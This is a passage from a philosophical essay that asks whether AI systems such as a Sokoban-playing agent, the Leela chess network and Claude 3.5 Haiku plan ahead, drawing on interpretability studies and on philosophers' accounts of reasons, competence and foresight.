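The philosopher Susan Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, proposes two requirements for a reason to be an agent's own. One is holism, which means roughly that what the agent does for that reason also depends on its other aims and information. The other is that the agent can make mistakes. She does not require the agent to be able to use what it knows in every kind of reasoning. An animal's reasons might work only in a particular social setting, for example, and still be its own.

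The requirement about mistakes separates the two cuckoos. If the ordinary chick pushes out a pebble, it wastes some effort but makes no mistake, because it predicted nothing about the pebble. The second chick does make a mistake if it pushes the pebble out because it expects the pebble to hatch.

The Sokoban agent is a good case for these tests because it learned from rewards alone, with no search program working out routes for it to store. It solves puzzles it has never seen, and in the examples researchers show, it filled in the rest of a longer route when they inserted only the start. It meets Hurley's requirements, at least in a simple form. Where it plans to push a box depends on the targets, the walls and the other boxes together. It can also be wrong about a route. When researchers reversed the values near a wall, the agent planned a path straight through it.

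Bush and colleagues tested the agent on levels with more boxes and targets than the usual four, and on levels where walls appeared and disappeared. They show examples in which it still formed plans. Walls in ordinary Sokoban are fixed, so training never rewarded the agent for responding to changes in them. Its ability to reroute must therefore come from something more general that it learned on ordinary levels. But the ability is inconsistent, since the agent did not always use a newly opened shortcut.

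This test is less informative for Leela, which carries no plan over from one turn to the next and so has nothing to revise. If it picks a different move after a piece moves, that shows only that it can work out a move for the new position.

The Sokoban agent plans routes even on boards with nobody to push the boxes. In this it resembles the cuckoo chick, since both carry on with a useful activity where it has no use. So the reason for planning at all may be free-floating, even though the reasons for each part of the route are inside the network. Walls still redirect the route, and targets still attract it.

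There is evidence that the Sokoban agent represents some of its goals. It builds its routes backwards from the targets, so it treats a target as somewhere a box should end up. In Haiku's couplet, "rabbit" is similarly the word that the rest of the line leads up to. But there is no evidence that the Sokoban agent represents solving the puzzle as worth doing, or that Haiku represents a reason for wanting the line to rhyme.

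Frankish's approach does not require a system to represent its goals internally. He thinks the simplest way to make sense of a chess computer is to credit it with only one desire, to play chess. People play for enjoyment, company or the thrill of competition, but a chess computer has no needs that would give it such motives. Human desires ultimately come from our need, as living things, to keep ourselves alive.

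The lack of needs matters for provision, but much less for minimal foresight. A system can represent a future state and act on it while pursuing a goal somebody else chose, as an employee does when planning a project the employer wanted.

### Evolution and human foresight

Being produced by a selection process does not rule out foresight, since people have foresight and evolution produced their ability to plan. Evolution itself does not plan. Someone who buys milk for tomorrow's breakfast is not usually thinking about reproductive success, and we attribute the foresight to that person rather than to evolution.

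People also do many things for reasons that are not their own. A review of Dennett's 2017 book in *The New York Review of Books* gives the examples of digesting a meal and moving the right muscles to grasp a doorknob. A person buying milk has a reason for picking up the carton, but probably has no reason in mind for how each finger closes around it. So one action can depend on both reasons the person has and reasons they have never considered.

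A system may have foresight even if none of its parts understands anything. Dennett points out that living cells are full of protein machinery that comprehends nothing, and he asks why comprehension should be the one ability that such parts cannot produce. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* raises a puzzle about his view. Dennett contrasts a termite castle with Antoni Gaudí's similar-looking *Sagrada Familia* in Barcelona, which had an architect who thought it out in advance. Yet he also holds that the brain is rather like a termite colony, which makes it less clear how Gaudí differs from the termites. One answer is that Gaudí knew what the church would look like and his idea of it guided the work, even though none of his neurons knew. Likewise, we should ask whether a whole network represents what is coming and uses that representation, not whether any single attention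 head understands chess.

The comparison with evolution does not settle the worry about Leela's search, because evolution had no plans for people to copy. But people also learn to plan from parents and teachers, and we still regard the plans they make as their own.

The critic can reply that people can represent their reasons and question them. We evolved a taste for sugar because it helped our ancestors survive. A person can learn this, decide that this taste is a poor reason to eat another biscuit, and not eat it. Frankish adds that people can commit themselves to a statement and use it as a premise in conscious reasoning about practical matters. Leela may represent a rook move that makes a sacrifice work, but there is no sign that it can consider this as a reason or question whether winning is worthwhile.

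This difference is important, and anyone who makes it a condition of ownership should reject premise 4 for Leela and the Sokoban agent. But it is too demanding as a condition of foresight in general. It would exclude children who can plan but can't yet explain themselves, and any jay or ape that prepares well for the future but cannot reflect on its reasons. Dennett doubts that comprehension begins at any principled point, and he notes that we have the same difficulty deciding when a young child understands numbers.

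Language models are a harder case because they can write fluently about their reasons, and what they write may not match what happened inside them, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's cosine calculation. Researchers could test this by asking a model, before it writes the second line of a rhyme, which rhyme word it plans to use and whether another would be better. They could then replace the features for "rabbit" with those for "habit" and ask again. If the model's account changed along with its plan, and its criticism of the word then led it to choose another, it would be representing and questioning a reason that was already influencing its choice of words.

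## From single cases to a general claim

Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku did settle on "rabbit" before it wrote its line, and that the foresight was its own. We would then have learned about one couplet. Premise 5 is that such cases support a general claim about the system, and the possible claims vary widely in strength.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Haiku planned the end of this line | An intervention on this couplet that changes the ending and the words leading up to it |
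| Haiku can plan the ends of lines in rhyming verse | The same result in many poems, chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out |
| Haiku has foresight | Similar results in many kinds of task, or evidence that one mechanism serves them all |

If a system plans ahead when writing one couplet, showing that it does so in verse generally is mostly a matter of testing more verse. Whether it plans ahead in other tasks too also depends on how it works internally.

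### How researchers chose their cases

Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they highlight are successes, which they call "existence proofs" and "undoubtedly a biased sample".

A biased sample can still prove that something exists, though not how common it is. When a trawler caught a coelacanth in 1938, that one fish showed that coelacanths had not died out, however many nets had come up without one. Similarly, one well-tested couplet could show that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, even if other prompts gave no insight.

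Jenner and colleagues also present their chess results as an existence proof and say they are not claiming that Leela looks ahead in every position. They kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. It was reasonable to drop Leela's failures, because if Leela was looking ahead along a wrong line, they would not have known which moves to search for.

This filter makes it almost impossible to estimate how often Leela looks ahead. It kept 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, and in more than 10% of those, cutting a single link between two squares had a large effect. Counting only these cases as look-ahead gives at least 0.25% of the original set, while counting every puzzle that passed the filter gives 2.5%. But Leela may also look ahead in many of the discarded puzzles, including easy ones, so the true share could be far higher. The share in ordinary games could also be different,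 since every puzzle in the original set has a single winning move.

Nainani and colleagues came closer to measuring how often a model plans. They took the first 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solved, without selecting for signs of planning. They counted the model as planning if an early feature promoted a later token and suppressing that feature changed the next token, changed at least one token in between, and removed the later token. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting "1" was already active when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

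By these criteria, the model planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11. The other 36 received neither label. So the model planned in 54% of the labeled tasks, but the share of all 60 could be from 22% to 82%. The criteria may also be too loose, because an intervention that merely sent the program down a different path could meet them.

A method that misses some plans will underestimate how common they are. If it finds a share $s$ of the plans that exist and never reports a false one, then

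$r_{\text{found}} = s \times r_{\text{true}}$

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. The true rate is 50% if their transcoder reveals every such plan, and about 71% if it reveals only 70% of them. Nobody knows what share it reveals for Haiku. Sampling is the easier problem, since about 100 randomly chosen poems would be enough to estimate, to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, how often the method finds a plan.

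### One ability or many

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that language models acquire planning piecemeal. The Qwen-3 models do not use one circuit for every planning task. Whether a model plans in a given task depends on its size, how complex the task is, how common it is in training, and how much planning would reduce the model's errors. A model may learn to choose "an" to fit a noun it has yet to write, but not to build a line toward its rhyme, because articles are much more common than couplets.

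They also suggest why planning might come late. In basic training, a model always continues from the correct text, even where it would have written something else. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", training supplies the "an", and the next prediction starts from there, so failing to plan leads to one bad prediction. A model that learns from its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan. This fits the Sokoban agent, which can make a puzzle unsolvable with one push and has the longest plans found in these studies. But its simple world and map-like layout may matter just as much.

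Maar and colleagues found more direct evidence of separate circuits. Besides couplets, they tested questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" or "heart". Steering a model towards the other noun at the question mark changed the answer and shifted the choice between "a" and "an". In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads that carry rhyme information contributed little to answering these questions, while a different head in a later layer seemed particularly important. Disrupting the rhyme heads should therefore do little harm to this model's choice of articles.

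There is also evidence for a more general claim. The shift between "a" and "an" appeared in all 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested, including models with only 1 billion parameters. By contrast, Hanna and Ameisen's two smallest models always wrote "a". The steering may explain some of this difference, because a vector computed from questions about hearts and eyes could carry information about the article as well as the noun.

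Hanna and Ameisen describe a recurring pattern in the successful circuits: features for the planned word activate other features, which then adjust the words leading up to it. Haiku worked backwards from a goal both when it calculated a cosine and when it wrote a couplet. But a common pattern does not imply a common mechanism. Octopuses and people both have eyes with a lens and a retina, even though their eyes evolved separately.

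Growth with scale is also compatible with separate circuits. Ma and Rui compared how well probes could predict a couplet's rhyme from the line break and from the first word of the next line. In the Gemma 3 family, the line break's advantage in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. The largest Llama model also had such an advantage, but it did not detectably use the information stored at the line break. Even where planning improves with size, a larger model may simply have room for more circuits. Ma and Rui leave open whether the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B is a general building block for planning or specific to the sounds of words.

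The strongest reason to take a shared mechanism seriously comes from arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Haiku that helps add numbers ending in 6 and 9. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the end time of an observation that began at minute 6. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the model could work out the year from when the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So a language model can use one component for tasks that look unrelated. No one has yet shown this for planning, and the result for Gemma 2 9B suggests that at least one model doesn't use a shared component for rhymes and articles.

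### From one case to another in the same system

Someone might extend Morgan's exception for independent evidence to Haiku and argue that because the model planned a couplet, we may also say that it planned the opening of a letter. This inference is reasonable only if both tasks draw on the same ability.

Evidence that an animal plans for one task may not show that it plans for others. Even if a scrub-jay does store food for the next morning's hunger, it may be unable to save a tool for later. And no one could have inferred from birds hiding food that Kabadayi and Osvath's ravens would succeed with stones and tokens.

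Human foresight is not perfectly unified either. A grandmaster who calculates many moves ahead may forget to book a train home from the tournament. The case of the amnesic patient K.C. suggests that playing chess does not depend on imagining future events. Maar and colleagues note that people plan ahead as they speak even though their general planning is limited. But the brain-damaged patients who struggled to imagine both a Christmas and a museum hall seem to have lost one ability that many thoughts about the future depend on. People can also describe a new problem in words and apply a method they learned elsewhere. So we have some reason to expect someone who plans well at work to manage a house move, though we are sometimes wrong.

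Researchers can test whether tasks share a mechanism by disabling the one a network uses for one task and measuring how much worse it does on others. In Sokoban, the evidence already favours one mechanism, since the same kernels extend routes on every board. Leela is less unified, even within chess, because different attention heads matter in different kinds of combination. For language models, researchers could remove whatever carries the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B and see whether the model gets worse at writing programs, answering questions or ending a story as its opening requires. If it did, but kept its grammar and general knowledge, the evidence of planning in rhyme would support claims about planning in those other tasks.

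### What a failure shows

A model that fails to plan in one task may lack the ability, or something may have stopped it from using the ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies cognitive science's distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, the way that capacity shows itself on a particular occasion. One success or failure is not enough to determine whether a model has the capacity.

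Millière and Rathkopf, whose paper introduced the term mechanistic chauvinism, define a language model's competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. This definition doesn't assume that the model knows anything. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide this competence.

A task may demand something irrelevant to the ability it is meant to test. In one study, models often did better when researchers compared the models' probabilities for "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when they asked the models which sentence was better.

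The model may not have enough computation. Another study tested a model that can refine its internal state repeatedly before answering. The model was told that someone put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars, and it had to say which was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of refinement and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more rounds.

Finally, one mechanism may interfere with another. A small transformer learned a general method for a kind of addition, but answers it had stored earlier kept spoiling its results until later training removed the memorised answers.

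Two of these obstacles have counterparts in the planning experiments. The Sokoban agent failed some puzzles that it could solve with extra time, and later layers of Leela sometimes overrode a solution that a middle layer had favoured. Neither kind of failure shows that the network can't look ahead.

A model can also plan and still fail. Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on writing a program that arranges digits into the largest possible number. They found that the base version planned towards the word "max", whereas the instruction-tuned version planned to sort the digits and got the right answer. In another task, the base model had two competing plans for a formula, and suppressing the wrong one produced the correct formula. These failures are still evidence of planning by the researchers' criteria, even though the model planned badly.

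The base model solved all 11 tasks in which the tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 in which it had planned. If the type of task made no difference, all six failures would fall among the planning tasks only about one time in 80. But the planning tasks may have been harder, and the researchers had chosen all the tasks because the tuned version could solve them.

An appeal to competence can excuse any failure, because anyone who wants to credit a model with foresight could blame the prompt, the time available or some interfering circuit. A claimed obstacle should therefore count only if removing it restores the ability. For example, extra time spent standing still let the Sokoban agent solve some puzzles it otherwise failed. By contrast, arithmetic was not the obstacle for the small Qwen-3 models that wrote "there are 1 dog", since they could do the subtraction. Their failure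 counts against their ability to plan in this task, although a better prompt might still reveal that ability.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin offer another way to limit such excuses. They say, roughly, that a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Because success must be reliable, one good couplet is not enough to credit a model with a capability. Researchers also need a definition of "tried" that does not depend on success. For rhymes, they might say that a model is trying if features for the right sound are active while it writes. They would then have to count plans instead of rhymes, because a model that improvises can rhyme reliably without planning.

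We should hold people to the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against dismissing people's mistakes as slips while treating a model's mistakes as proof that it lacks an ability. Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the related habit of judging other creatures against an inflated picture of human ability. If a hungry shopper buys too many treats, they have planned badly for the week, but we wouldn't conclude that they have no foresight. But we have plenty of other evidence about people's foresight. For most language models we have results from only a few tasks, so each failure tells us more about how far the ability extends.

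### Stating the task and the horizon

A claim that covers more than one case without crediting the system with general foresight should say what the system does, how far ahead it looks, and when it looks ahead. For the best-studied cases, such claims might read as follows.

| System | Task | Horizon | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's policy network | Choosing a move in tactical chess puzzles | The player's next move after the present one, with faint traces up to the player's fourth | Puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not; clearest when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to |
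| The Sokoban agent | Routing boxes to targets | Dozens of steps | Boards close to the size used in training; extra time helps |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ending a line of rhyming verse | One line, or about seven words | Features for planned words in about half of the poems examined |
| Qwen-3, 14 billion parameters | Choosing "an" to fit a coming noun | About two tokens | English prompts that describe the noun, provided the features represent the noun and not only the topic |

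The horizon here is how far ahead the represented state lies, unlike METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete. This horizon can't be used to rank these systems, because fifty steps of Sokoban are easier to foresee than fifty moves of chess. In Sokoban, a push has one predictable result and no opponent replies.

The conditions matter because they indicate where the ability may fail. Millière and Buckner describe the sceptical view that language models succeed mainly in cases similar to their training examples and generalise unreliably beyond them. The Sokoban agent partly fits this description. It solves new puzzles of a familiar size, but its routes stop short on much larger boards. Readers told only that the agent "has foresight" would not expect this limit. If they also knew its task, horizon and conditions, they would at least know to test it on a larger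 board before relying on it.

A critic may object that this is no longer foresight in the ordinary sense. When we say that someone has foresight, we mean that she tends to see trouble coming, including kinds she has not met before, rather than that she anticipates the ends of rhyming lines. If we can narrow the task as much as we like, even a thermostat that starts heating at 6:20 would have foresight about the temperature at 7:00.

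The thermostat does meet the minimal definition, and so does a network that uses a representation of a coming word to choose the present one. In ordinary speech, we also limit such claims to particular domains, as when we call somebody a shrewd planner in business but hopeless with their own money. Millière and Rathkopf would also resist making the human version a requirement. They borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's idea of "investigative kinds", in which researchers use human abilities to decide what to look for first, but not to fix what counts. Their findings may eventually require new categories that suit language models better than ours do.

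But if the categories change, keeping the old word will mislead listeners, because they will go on assuming what it usually implies. The critic is right about the unqualified sentence "Haiku has foresight", which suggests a broader ability than any experiment on couplets has tested. If a company believed that sentence, it might let the model decide how much stock to order for the winter.
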